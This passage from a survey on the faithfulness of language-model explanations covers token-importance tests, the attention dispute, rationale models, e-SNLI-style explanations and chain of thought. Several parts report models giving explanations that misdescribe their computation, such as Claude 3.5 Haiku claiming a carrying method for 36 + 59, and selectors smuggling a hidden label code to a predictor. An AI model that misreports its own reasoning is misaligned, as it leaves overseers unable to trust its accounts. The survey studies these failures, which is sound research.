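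A chain of thought also complicates scoring because it becomes part of the input for the answer. Suppose the model reads "not bad", writes that the reviewer negates a negative word, and then outputs "positive". Scores for "positive" may fall mostly on the words "negates a negative", and "not" may get little, although it is the reason the model wrote those words. To capture the influence of "not", a researcher has to trace it through the model's own text or score the prompt's effect on the reasoning and answer together. CC-SHAP compares a model's token scores for its answer with those for its explanation, which can differ because scores depend on the output being explained.

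## How token-importance scores are tested, and where they mislead

Most tests of token scores delete words from a text and check whether the model's output changes as much as the scores imply. However, a text with half its words missing is unlike anything the model was trained on, and much of the work on these tests is about that problem.

### Deleting the top tokens, or everything else

Two measures have become standard since DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, applied them to a benchmark of seven datasets. People have marked the words or sentences in these datasets that support the correct label. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the predicted label's probability when a researcher deletes the explanation's tokens. *Sufficiency* is the fall when the researcher keeps those tokens and deletes the rest:

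$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

Here x is the full text, r is the set of tokens in the explanation, and $m(\cdot)_j$ is the probability the model gives to label j, the label it predicted for the full text. Suppose a classifier gives "entailment" a probability of 0.9 on the full text, 0.3 without the tokens in r, and 0.8 with only those tokens. Comprehensiveness is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Both are good results, though the name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower number is better.

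An explanation can do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. If a review contains both "superb" and "loved", and either word is enough for the model to predict "positive", an explanation that marks only "superb" has a sufficiency near 0, which is good. Its comprehensiveness is also near 0, which is bad, because the model still predicts "positive" from "loved" when "superb" is removed.

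Testing scores by deleting tokens requires choosing which tokens to delete, so DeYoung and colleagues used cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 50% of tokens and averaged the results. They tested three kinds of score on a classifier that combines BERT with a recurrent network. Each cell of the table gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

| Scores | Film reviews | Fact checking | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
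| Attention | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.105 / 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.180 / 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.437 / 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 / 0.330 | 0.034 / 0.122 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

LIME did best on all three tasks. But LIME fits its scores to the model's outputs on texts with words deleted, which closely resembles the test itself, so we would expect it to do well. Attention was no better than random choice for fact checking, and on NLI its sufficiency was worse than random. On film reviews, a researcher who judged the methods by their agreement with the words people had marked would have picked the wrong one, because attention agreed best (0.417, against 0.280 for LIME, where 1 is perfect) but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods.

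### Texts the model has never seen

If we keep only the top-scoring half of the words in the mice premise, the classifier receives something like "mice wine red lived longer". If its probability for "entailment" falls, the missing words may have mattered, or the classifier may be reacting to a broken sentence. A rise is just as hard to interpret. On a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, DeYoung and colleagues measured a sufficiency of −0.154 for LIME, meaning the model was more confident with LIME's top tokens than with the whole passage. We can't tell from this score whether LIME removed distracting text or the model is overconfident on fragments.

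Random deletion is a useful but rough baseline, because it sometimes removes important words and damages the grammar in a different way. For NLI, deleting random tokens lowered the probability by 0.081 on average, so most of the 0.105 drop for attention could come from simply deleting words.

In 2019, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a more thorough solution called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher deletes the top-scoring features from every training and test example, trains a new model on what remains, so that texts with gaps are normal for it, and measures how much accuracy falls. DeYoung and colleagues describe their averages as similar in concept to ROAR, except that they reuse the existing model.

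Retraining takes a lot of compute, because every scoring method needs a new model at every cut-off. Four methods and five cut-offs require 20 models. Retraining also changes what the test measures: ROAR tests whether the top words hold information that the rest of the text lacks, so it can give a faithful explanation a low score. Suppose the original model relied only on "superb", and the scores correctly reflect this. After a researcher deletes "superb" everywhere, the new model can learn to use "loved" and lose hardly any accuracy. A new model can also learn to predict the label from the gaps, for example if the deleted words are usually at the end of negative reviews.

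A developer can instead train the original model on texts with gaps. Madsen and colleagues do this with Steerling-8B, a *diffusion language model*, which learns to restore hidden tokens. During training, a mask token replaces each token with probability t, which varies from 0 to 1, so the training texts range from complete to fully hidden. Madsen and colleagues claim that this puts token removal within the training distribution by construction. That is a good reason to trust a deletion test on such a model more than usual, but it's not quite a guarantee, because random masking rarely hides exactly the most important words and nothing else, as a comprehensiveness test does. This approach also doesn't help test the many models that developers trained on complete text.

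### Keeping the amount of text equal

For a generative model that already exists, a researcher can remove words less abruptly. In a test that Zhao and Shan introduced in 2024, a token's score is the probability of keeping it. A token with a score of 0.8 keeps its vector in about 80% of the altered copies, and zeros replace the vector in the others. The test compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance:

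$$H(p,p')=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left[\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{p'_i}\right)^2\right]^{1/2}$$

This distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. Let $H_0$ be the distance when every input vector is zero. Soft sufficiency is $(H_0-H)/H_0$, with negative values set to 0. If $H_0$ is 0.8 and $H$ is 0.2 for the altered text, soft sufficiency is 0.75. For soft comprehensiveness, each token's score is its probability of being removed, and the measure is $H/H_0$. Higher values are better for both measures.

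Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this test. If a method gives every word a high score, the test keeps more of the text, which brings the output closer to the original. On long film reviews, the test kept 80 tokens on average with random scores, but only 18 to 21 with four gradient-based methods. Random scores got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, better than all six existing methods in the comparison.

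Their correction is to raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where m is the number of tokens. Suppose one method scores four tokens 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another gives them the squares of those numbers, 0.81, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04. The order is the same, but the old test would keep 2.1 tokens on average for one method and 1.37 for the other. With π = 0.525, α is 1 for the higher scores and 1/2 for the lower ones, and the two methods get identical results.

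Huang and Chan tested eight scoring methods and random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three classification datasets and two free-text generation datasets. One of the eight methods was their own Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. For every input they tried 19 values of π between 0.05 and 0.95, made 15 random alterations at each value, and took the area under the resulting curve.

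Every method beat random scores on average sufficiency for both models, by roughly 0.03 to 0.10, but none was clearly best. The comprehensiveness results were much weaker. For one model, random scores averaged 0.499 and the best method 0.520. For the other, three of the eight methods, including attention, did worse than random. On short film reviews, random scores beat all eight methods on one model and seven of the eight on the other.

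Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, which Huang and Chan present as strong performance. But on the model where its lead was large, the lead comes from one dataset of yes/no questions, where the measure can go well above 1 and Grad-ELLM scored 2.398. Without that dataset, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55, slightly below plain attention at 0.57.

Huang and Chan also report that the methods beat random scores only when π is above about 0.5. They can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task at all or because the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order. Their correction makes the comparison between methods fairer, but they acknowledge that it doesn't fix the off-distribution problem, since a row of zeros doesn't correspond to a word.

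In the main experiments, the model recomputes its attention weights on the altered text. In a second version, Huang and Chan freeze the attention weights from the original run, so only the content of the altered tokens changes. A word like "not" that works mainly by redirecting attention would have a smaller measured effect in this version.

### The dispute about attention

The doubts about attention go back to *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Its main models are recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions. A single attention layer then averages the resulting vectors, and the model predicts from the average.

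The first test compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out deletion, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two methods put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlation with gradients was about 0.4 on NLI and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. Replacing the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately raised the correlations to between 0.5 and 0.6 on NLI and about 0.65 on newsgroup posts. This suggests that the correlations were low because the recurrent network mixes information between words. Its vector at the position of "wine", for example, also carries information about the words around it, so a high weight there may have little to do with "wine".

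Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for the most different set of weights that would leave the output almost unchanged (within 0.01 for classification). For one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the new ones on "was", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 for "positive" in both cases. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a picture that highlights "waste" is misleading. The hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in those records decide the label, and moving attention away from them did change the output.

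In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept the correlation results but object to how Jain and Wallace altered the attention weights. A model computes these weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace cut that connection by choosing new weights separately for each text. A 179-word film review has 179 weights to adjust and one output to preserve, so the search unsurprisingly succeeded. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention may be *an* explanation without being the only one.

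They also checked whether the models needed attention. With equal weights on all words, the F1 score on news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Changing the weights can't reveal much about a model that does almost as well with equal weights, so they dropped two datasets.

For a fairer test, they trained a complete second model, with one set of parameters for all texts, to imitate the first one's outputs while making its attention weights as different as possible. This worked, though the weights differed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. On the long film reviews of the IMDb dataset, the second model was as accurate as the first, and its weights differed by 0.405 on a measure with a maximum of about 0.69.

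Finally, they gave different sets of attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours, and measured how well it learned the task. The table shows F1 scores.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
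| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, and on both sets of film reviews the imitating model's weights did worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention picks up something meaningful about the words. That seems right, but it is a finding about the task, because weights can point to words that are useful for judging a film review without showing that the original model relied on them. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that different weights can go with the same predictions, which is the most important point for faithfulness, and that this should caution anyone looking for one true account of the model in its attention.

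How easily attention weights can change also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training the same kind of imitating model for question answering and NLI failed to produce different ones.

Transformers have many attention layers instead of one, so neither side's results carry over directly. The newer evidence is still mostly against raw weights. In Cunningham and Cirone's token-removal tests, plain attention did worst of four measures on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Just multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector helped. In Huang and Chan's tests, however, attention clearly beat random scores on sufficiency. So attention weights contain some information about which tokens matter, but a high weight alone is poor evidence that a token drove the prediction. This also matters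 for TRIPLEx, which ranks its triples by attention.

### When methods disagree, and when they agree

Two methods can score the same words differently and both be correct because they measure different things, as deletion and Shapley values did for "not bad". A user who gets conflicting lists of words has to decide what to measure before choosing a list.

Scoring methods can agree with each other and still be poor predictors of what affects a model's output. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) scored units inside the small language model GPT-2 instead of input tokens. The units came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites the model's vectors as long lists of numbers, mostly zeros, in which a single number often corresponds to a recognisable theme. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed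 fairly well on which units mattered for film-review sentiment, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But when Xie and Al-Moubayed changed the units directly and measured the effect on GPT-2's output, the effect's correlation with the scores was at most 0.28, and the scores did not help predict its direction.

The scoring methods may not be the only problem. They explained a separate small classifier that Xie and Al-Moubayed had trained on the units, while the effects were measured on GPT-2 itself. For a linear version of that classifier, the three methods gave identical and exact scores, yet the correlation with the effects on GPT-2 was still only 0.26. Agreement between the methods is therefore evidence about the classifier rather than about GPT-2.

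Retraining is another source of disagreement. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose "superb" and "loved" nearly always occur together. Training can then produce two equally accurate models, one that relies more on "superb" and one that relies more on "loved". A faithful ranking has to put a different word first for each model, a stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete ranking has to place one of the words above the other. Someone who wants to explain one particular model can give up stability, so the result matters more to someone who wants to learn from the scores which words are important in general.

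### What one number per token cannot express

Leemann and colleagues' theorem about repeated words rules out fixed token scores for one-layer transformers without position vectors. It also rules out scores that depend on a token's position, except for models whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

This affects deletion scores and deletion tests differently. In such a transformer, "bad bad bad" gives the same output as "bad", so deleting any one of the three words changes nothing and each gets a leave-one-out score of 0. But the three words are the whole text and together determine the output completely, so a comprehensiveness test that deletes all three would find a large effect despite the zero scores. Real models have position vectors and more layers, which make the effect less extreme, but Leemann and colleagues show that BERT has a similar problem. When they joined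 two pieces of film review, BERT's output for the combined text was not the sum of its outputs for the two pieces, unlike the output of a model that adds up word weights.

They also argue that this limits what people can learn about the data from explanations. If the true rule in the data is a sum of word weights, a linear model can learn it, and an explanation of that model will recover the weights. A transformer of this kind can't represent the rule, so an explanation of the transformer can't recover it either.

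*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-feature scores fail even for very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead, which for text could mean giving the phrase "not bad" one score. A person or an algorithm then has to choose the groups.

### An impossibility theorem for SHAP and integrated gradients

An attribution method is complete if its importance scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline. This property was meant to give the scores a clear meaning. People often use importance scores to predict what a model would do if one feature changed slightly, for example whether a higher credit score would help a loan applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness can make the scores useless for such predictions, because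 a user of a complete method can't be sure of doing better than random guessing.

We can see why with two models that each take a single input. Both output 0 at the baseline, where the input is 0, and 1 at the real input, which is 1.

- The output of model A rises steadily, and reaches 1.1 when the input is 1.1.
- The output of model B rises to 1.2 when the input is 0.8 and then falls, so that it is 1 at the real input and 0.9 when the input is 1.1.

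The scores must add up to 1 − 0 = 1, so the only feature gets a score of 1 in both models. A user who takes the positive score to mean that a higher input gives a higher output is right about model A but wrong about model B. The plain gradient at the real input is positive for A and negative for B, so this simpler method gives the correct answer for both.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of a test between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". *Specificity* is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the worst model of its kind. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects with probability 0.3 has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, which add up to 1. With scores from a complete and linear method,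 the user can't guarantee a better total. The theorem has conditions:

- The method is complete and *linear*, which means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients qualify.
- The models under consideration are varied enough to include many piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks are, while linear models are not, and most methods explain linear models correctly.
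- The feature can vary continuously around the real input, and the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood.

This is a worst-case result. SHAP may be right about a particular trained model, but you can't tell from the scores alone. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for polynomial models and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets.

None of those datasets is text, and words don't vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for features with more than a few distinct values. That would include a position that can hold any word in the vocabulary, but not a feature that is only "present" or "absent". The practical warning still applies to text, because one of the false conclusions they list is that a score of zero means the model is insensitive to the feature. In "not bad", "bad" had a Shapley value of 0, but removing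 it lowered the output by 0.6. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs, such as the phrase with "bad" deleted to see what happens without it.

### Predicting from the selected words alone

All these problems arise because the scores are computed separately from the prediction. In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola proposed building the explanation into the model instead. A selector network decides whether to include each token in an extractive rationale, and a predictor network outputs the label from that rationale.

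The selector can learn without human highlights. Because a yes/no choice has no gradient, it is trained by sampling different selections and making those that lead to correct labels more likely. Penalties keep the selections short. DeYoung and colleagues call such models inherently faithful because we know which words the predictor used, so they measured only how well the selections agreed with human highlights.

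But the selector reads the whole text, and training rewards it for passing on anything that helps the predictor, including a code for the label, such as a dash that it selects for only one class of text. Training doesn't penalize this, because the predicted labels are correct and the selection is very short. A sufficiency test on the predictor would also miss the problem, because the dash alone produces the prediction. The explanation leaves out the words that decided the label, because the selector used them without passing them on.

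The results of DeYoung and colleagues show that the selected words may have little to do with the evidence. On fact checking, a selector trained without human highlights chose nothing that people had marked, yet the predictor reached an F1 score of 0.718. Training the selector on the highlights as well raised its overlap with them to 0.234, but the predictor's score rose only to 0.719. The predictor therefore hardly benefited from the words people considered relevant. This doesn't prove that the selector used a code, since training can also fail, as it did for two of the other datasets.

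Human highlights can also reveal the label. In the benchmark's NLI dataset, the instructions required annotators to mark at least one premise word for entailment, words in both sentences for contradiction, and only hypothesis words for neutral. A selector that follows this pattern must predict the label before choosing words. A predictor that receives no premise words can then answer "neutral" without using the content of the words it does receive.

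Developers can make such codes less likely by training the two networks separately, so that the selector is not trained to help the predictor. One version, which DeYoung and colleagues attribute to work from 2020, uses importance scores from one model to choose the words and trains an independent model on them. The selection is then a reliable record of what the second model received, but explaining why the first model scored those words highly still requires a post-hoc method.

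### Words without their text

Setzu and colleagues object that scored tokens mean little outside their text. They say such explanations assume that the user still has the input text when reading the explanation, which they call the "input permanence assumption".

This objection is about usefulness rather than faithfulness, because a list of scores can perfectly predict the effect of every deletion and still be unreadable on its own. In many applications, highlighting the words in the original text easily solves this problem. The objection is stronger when the text is too long to read or the user isn't allowed to see it, as with confidential medical records.

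Showing the full text with an extractive rationale can mislead readers. Suppose the predictor received only "long" and "mice". A reader who sees those words highlighted in a text that says "did not live as long" will also read the "not", and may wrongly assume the predictor received it too. An explanation that makes sense without the text avoids this problem, but it needs structure beyond the extracted words, and that structure may not reflect the model.

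## How models produce natural-language explanations

A sentence can state how words relate to each other, which token scores cannot, but a model has to learn to write such sentences. For NLI, models usually learn this from *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), which adds human-written explanations to SNLI, an existing dataset of 570,000 labelled sentence pairs.

### What people wrote for e-SNLI

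Camburu and colleagues gave crowd workers a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label. The workers highlighted the words they considered essential for the label, then wrote an explanation that had to use at least half of those words. For example, one worker explained why "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" entails "A man is touching a truck" by writing, "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it."

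Camburu and colleagues asked workers for explanations that make sense without the sentence pair. Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation and test pair has three. Many workers used templates such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", so the researchers searched for these and had 11% of the explanations rewritten. In a sample of 1,000, they still found an error rate of 9.6% overall and almost 20% for entailment, where workers often justified only part of the hypothesis.

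The workers explained why a label is correct, not why any model predicted it.

Camburu and colleagues also trained networks that received only the hypothesis. One got 66 of 100 test labels right, but another wrote correct explanations for only about 7 of the same 100 pairs. A model can therefore often predict the label without information it needs to write a correct explanation. Even when it has that information, it can use it in the explanation and still predict the label by a shortcut.

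### What the answer has to depend on

The main designs differ in whether the answer or the explanation comes first. In the table, an arrow means that the item on the left is an input to the item on the right.

| Design | Causal order | What the explanation can depend on | Can the answer ignore the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | input → answer; input + answer → explanation | input and answer | yes |
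| Explain, then predict | input → explanation → answer | input | no, but its style may be enough |
| One model writes both, answer first | input → answer; input + answer → explanation | input and answer | yes |
| One explanation per label, then a choice | input → an explanation for each label; input + explanations → answer | input and the label to defend | depends on how the choosing module works |
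| Ask for reasons after the answer | input → answer; input + answer + request → explanation | the whole conversation so far | yes |
| Chain of thought | input → reasoning; input + reasoning → answer | input | yes |

Camburu and colleagues built the first two designs with recurrent networks. In their predict-then-explain system, one network turns the sentence pair into a vector, and a classifier predicts the label from it. A second network then writes the explanation from the same vector, with the label as its first word. Adding explanations barely changed accuracy (83.96%, against 84.01% without them). But among the first 100 test pairs, only 35% of those labeled correctly also had a correct explanation.

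During training, the first word is always the correct label, but in use it is the predicted label. The second network therefore learns only from explanations people wrote for correct labels, and has no training in explaining wrong predictions.

In Camburu and colleagues' explain-then-predict system, one network writes an explanation and a separate network predicts the label from that text alone. They report that accuracy fell to 81.71% with the better of two versions, while the share of correct explanations rose to 64%. Explaining first may not be the only reason for the rise, because they also trained and selected the system purely for its explanations and added attention. Without attention, the share was 50%.

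Kumar and Talukdar (2020) argue in *NILE* that the label's dependence on the text is not a strong reason to trust the explanation. The first network must already have inferred the label to write a suitable explanation, and people phrase their explanations differently for each label. A classifier that read only the human explanations in e-SNLI got 96.83% of the labels right. If the text has the form "X does not imply Y", the second network can output "neutral" without using X or Y. A selector can reveal the label in a similar way by passing on a dash for only one class of text.

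An explanation may also lack information that the second network needs. "A woman is a person" is a good explanation for entailment if the hypothesis is "A person is in the park", and for contradiction if it is "Nobody is in the park". Wiegreffe and colleagues measured how much accuracy improves when the original input is supplied along with a human explanation. It rose only from 97.7% to 98.7% on e-SNLI, but from 68.6% to 80.8% on commonsense questions with explanations from *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019).

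Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly writes explain-then-predict with the input x in both steps:

$$z\sim p(z\mid x),\qquad \hat y\sim p(\hat y\mid x,z)$$

where z is the explanation and ŷ the answer. This solves the problem of missing information, but the second step can now predict the answer from x and ignore z.

### One model for the label and the explanation

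In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) replaced the separate networks with a single T5 model. They fine-tuned it to write a label and then an explanation when the input starts with the word "explain". For a film review that complains about the acting, the target output is "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". Without the word "explain", the model writes only the label.

Such models are often said to predict and explain jointly, but a model that writes the label first computes

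$$p(\hat y,z\mid x)=p(\hat y\mid x)\,p(z\mid x,\hat y)$$

which is the order of predict-then-explain. The difference from two separate networks is that both outputs come from the same parameters, so training on explanations could change how the model computes its labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that it need not, because a model this large might learn both tasks well without sharing information between them.

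Narang and colleagues showed that a model can learn to label examples from one dataset and to explain labels from another. They trained the largest WT5 model on e-SNLI, which has both labels and explanations, and on MNLI, a second NLI dataset that has only labels. Human raters accepted 82% of the explanations the model then wrote for MNLI. Narang and colleagues warn, however, that the model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

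### NILE: an explanation for every label

Kumar and Talukdar wanted a system whose dependence on its explanations could be tested. They fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, each on the human explanations for one label. Every copy has to argue for its label, so for the man leaning over the truck, one of them must write a reason why he is not touching it. A second module, based on the BERT-like model RoBERTa, then scores the explanations. In the simplest version, the score for label k is

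$$l_k=W\,F(x,t_k)$$

where x is the sentence pair, $t_k$ is the explanation for label k, F is the module's output vector and W is a set of learned weights. The label with the highest score becomes the prediction. If F ignored the explanations, all three labels would get the same score, so the module has to use them somehow.

Other structures don't guarantee that the prediction depends on the explanations. In another version, the module receives the sentence pair and all three explanations as one text. When Kumar and Talukdar erased the explanations, this version's accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.2%. The simple version's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 33.8%, about the accuracy of guessing among three labels.

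Even that large drop was misleading. Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different sentence pair, and the simple version still got 88.1% right. The module had apparently learned to recognise which label an explanation supports, and then judged from the sentence pair whether that label was correct. It needed an explanation as input but made little use of the explanation's content.

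To correct this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which the right explanation had to score higher than unrelated ones of the same type. After that, swapping the explanations lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%. NILE still reached 90.7% on SNLI's test set, close to the 91.5% of a RoBERTa classifier without explanations. They accept that the module may have learned other shortcuts, but they can test for each one they think of.

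Setzu and colleagues classify NILE as post-hoc, but by the definition used here it is closer to an explanation by design, because the prediction comes after the explanations and depends on them. The explanation for the predicted label can still leave out part of the reason for the prediction. For example, in a version of NILE that also counts evidence against a label, the entailment explanation "A dog is a cat" would count in favour of contradiction, but a user shown only the contradiction explanation would not see it.

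### Asking a language model for its reasons

A user can ask a current large language model a question and then ask for the reasons behind its answer. The model has already answered by then, so the answer can't depend on the explanation. When the model writes the explanation, it can draw on everything in the conversation, including the answer, and may justify an answer that it reached in some other way.

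When a transformer generates an explanation, it can attend to vectors that it computed while processing the question and generating the answer. These vectors carry some information about the earlier computation, but nothing in this design ensures that the explanation includes it. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that genuine introspection is unlikely because language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. This is perhaps slightly too strong, since the vectors provide some access.

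Asking for reasons in the same prompt as the answer can change the answer, because the request is part of the model's input. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which asking for explanations made predictions less accurate. In experiments with models that process images and text, *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found that predictions can also change significantly depending on whether the explanation comes before or after the answer. Fine-tuning on explanations reduced this effect but did not remove it. If users change the prompt to get an explanation, it may therefore describe a different prediction from the one they wanted to understand.

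In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its reasoning before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight examples in the prompt with the intermediate steps written out. In one test question, a cafeteria starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, and the model must say how many it has. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only the answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

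Wei and colleagues also tested why writing out reasoning before the answer helps. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, putting the reasoning after the answer gave about the same accuracy as no reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots, which gives the model extra tokens to compute with but no content, also gave about the same accuracy. These results are good evidence that the answers to hard problems often depend on the written steps, but the steps brought little or no improvement on problems that need only one step.

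The result is also an average over many problems. For any single answer, the model still has the question in its input and can ignore the reasoning it wrote. Wei and colleagues call a chain of thought an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but add that fully describing the computations behind an answer remains an open question.

### What training rewards

For a model trained on human explanations, the usual objective is to make those explanations more probable. If a person's explanation z* has m tokens, the loss is

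$$\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p_\theta\bigl(z^*_t\mid x,y^*,z^*_{<t}\bigr)$$

where y* is the correct label, $z^*_{<t}$ are the tokens before position t, and θ stands for the model's parameters. This is the form for a system that writes the label first; an explain-first system leaves out y*. Camburu and colleagues combine it with the loss for the label:

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}$$

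They chose α = 0.6 because it gave the best label accuracy. WT5 doesn't need this weighting because the label is the first part of the target text.

Neither term measures whether the explanation matches how the model computed its label. In the mice example, one model might count shared words and another compare meanings. If both give the human explanation a probability of 2%, both have an explanation loss of −log 0.02, or about 3.9. If the word-counting model then gives some probability to a true description of its method, such as "nine of the eleven words also occur in the premise", and the probability of the human explanation falls to 1%, its loss rises to about 4.6. Training would therefore lower the probability of the more faithful explanation.

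The objective does produce text that people like. Raters accepted 90% of the explanations that the largest WT5 model wrote for e-SNLI, and 78% of the dataset's own. The model also scored 33.7 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference explanations, while people scored 22.5. Narang and colleagues think the model has picked up incidental habits of the people who wrote the dataset, and they don't conclude that its explanations are better than human ones.

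Developers of current language models usually also train them on human preferences. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its prediction becomes a reward r(x, z) for a response z to a prompt x. The raters see the prompt and the responses but not the model's computation, so the reward cannot measure whether an explanation matches that computation. Herrewijnen and colleagues link the high plausibility of self-explanations to this kind of training, which favours coherent, helpful responses, and to models' tendency to agree with the user.

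A model's explanations can still become faithful as a by-product of training, because the facts that make a label correct are useful for both predicting and explaining it. But these objectives don't ensure faithfulness, so some researchers have added rewards for it.

### Using one black box to explain another

Setzu and colleagues object to explanations from an external text generator because they are limited by what the generator can write. The generator is also a black box, so a user who doubts the classifier has reason to doubt the generator too.

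NILE's results on MNLI support the objection. NILE learned from SNLI, whose premises are image captions, while MNLI covers many other kinds of text. NILE got 72.9% of the MNLI labels right, compared with 79.3% for a classifier without explanations. On SNLI, the gap was less than one point. Human judges found, on average, about 46 of NILE's first 100 MNLI explanations correct. The worse explanations probably lowered NILE's accuracy, since its predictions depended on them.

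The objection applies less directly to a self-explanation, which is written by the model being studied. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced models' self-explanations with explanations of the same answers by models from other families. In all five families tested, the self-explanations were better for predicting the original model's answers to related questions. Which model writes the explanation does seem to matter, although doing better than another model's guess is a fairly weak test of faithfulness.

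A model can also select explanations that people have already written. Ruggeri, Lippi and Torroni (2021), in *Combining Transformers with Natural Language Explanations*, store sentences by legal experts, such as why a contract is unfair if the provider can change it at any time. Their classifier compares a contract clause with each stored sentence, adds a weighted sum of the sentence vectors to the clause's vector, and predicts from the result. The sentences with high weights are the explanation, so the method can only give reasons that the experts wrote. The classifier may not need these sentences, however, because it also keeps the clause's own vector. The weights are attention weights, so the doubts about using attention as an explanation apply here too.

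Generated text can express things that token scores and stored sentences often cannot. Narang and colleagues give the example of a city government that denied protesters a permit "because they feared violence". A reader knows that "they" means the government, because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters. That fact isn't in the text, so highlighting couldn't show it. Generated text can also express that something is missing. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a child and a woman, and the hypothesis describes a daughter and her mother. The human explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother." High scores for "daughter" and "mother" would only show that these words matter.

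This freedom also makes such explanations harder to check. A deletion test can't check the fact about governments, because that fact isn't in the input.

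## Why a free-text rationale can differ from what drove the answer

A model that answers a question and explains its answer computes two things. Cheah and colleagues write them as separate functions:

$$Y=f_\theta(X,U_Y),\qquad Z=g_\theta(X,Y,U_Z)$$

Here X is the prompt, Y the answer, Z the explanation and θ the model's parameters. $U_Y$ stands for everything else that affects the answer, such as tendencies the model picked up in training, and $U_Z$ for everything else that affects the explanation. An explanation can fit X and Y perfectly and still leave out $U_Y$, or part of X, such as a hint in the prompt that changed the answer. A chain of thought can leave out the same things, even though it comes before the answer.

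### How a model adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how information flows through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic. One of the prompts asked for 36 + 59. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), two paths inside the model work in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. If the estimate is in the nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

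When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

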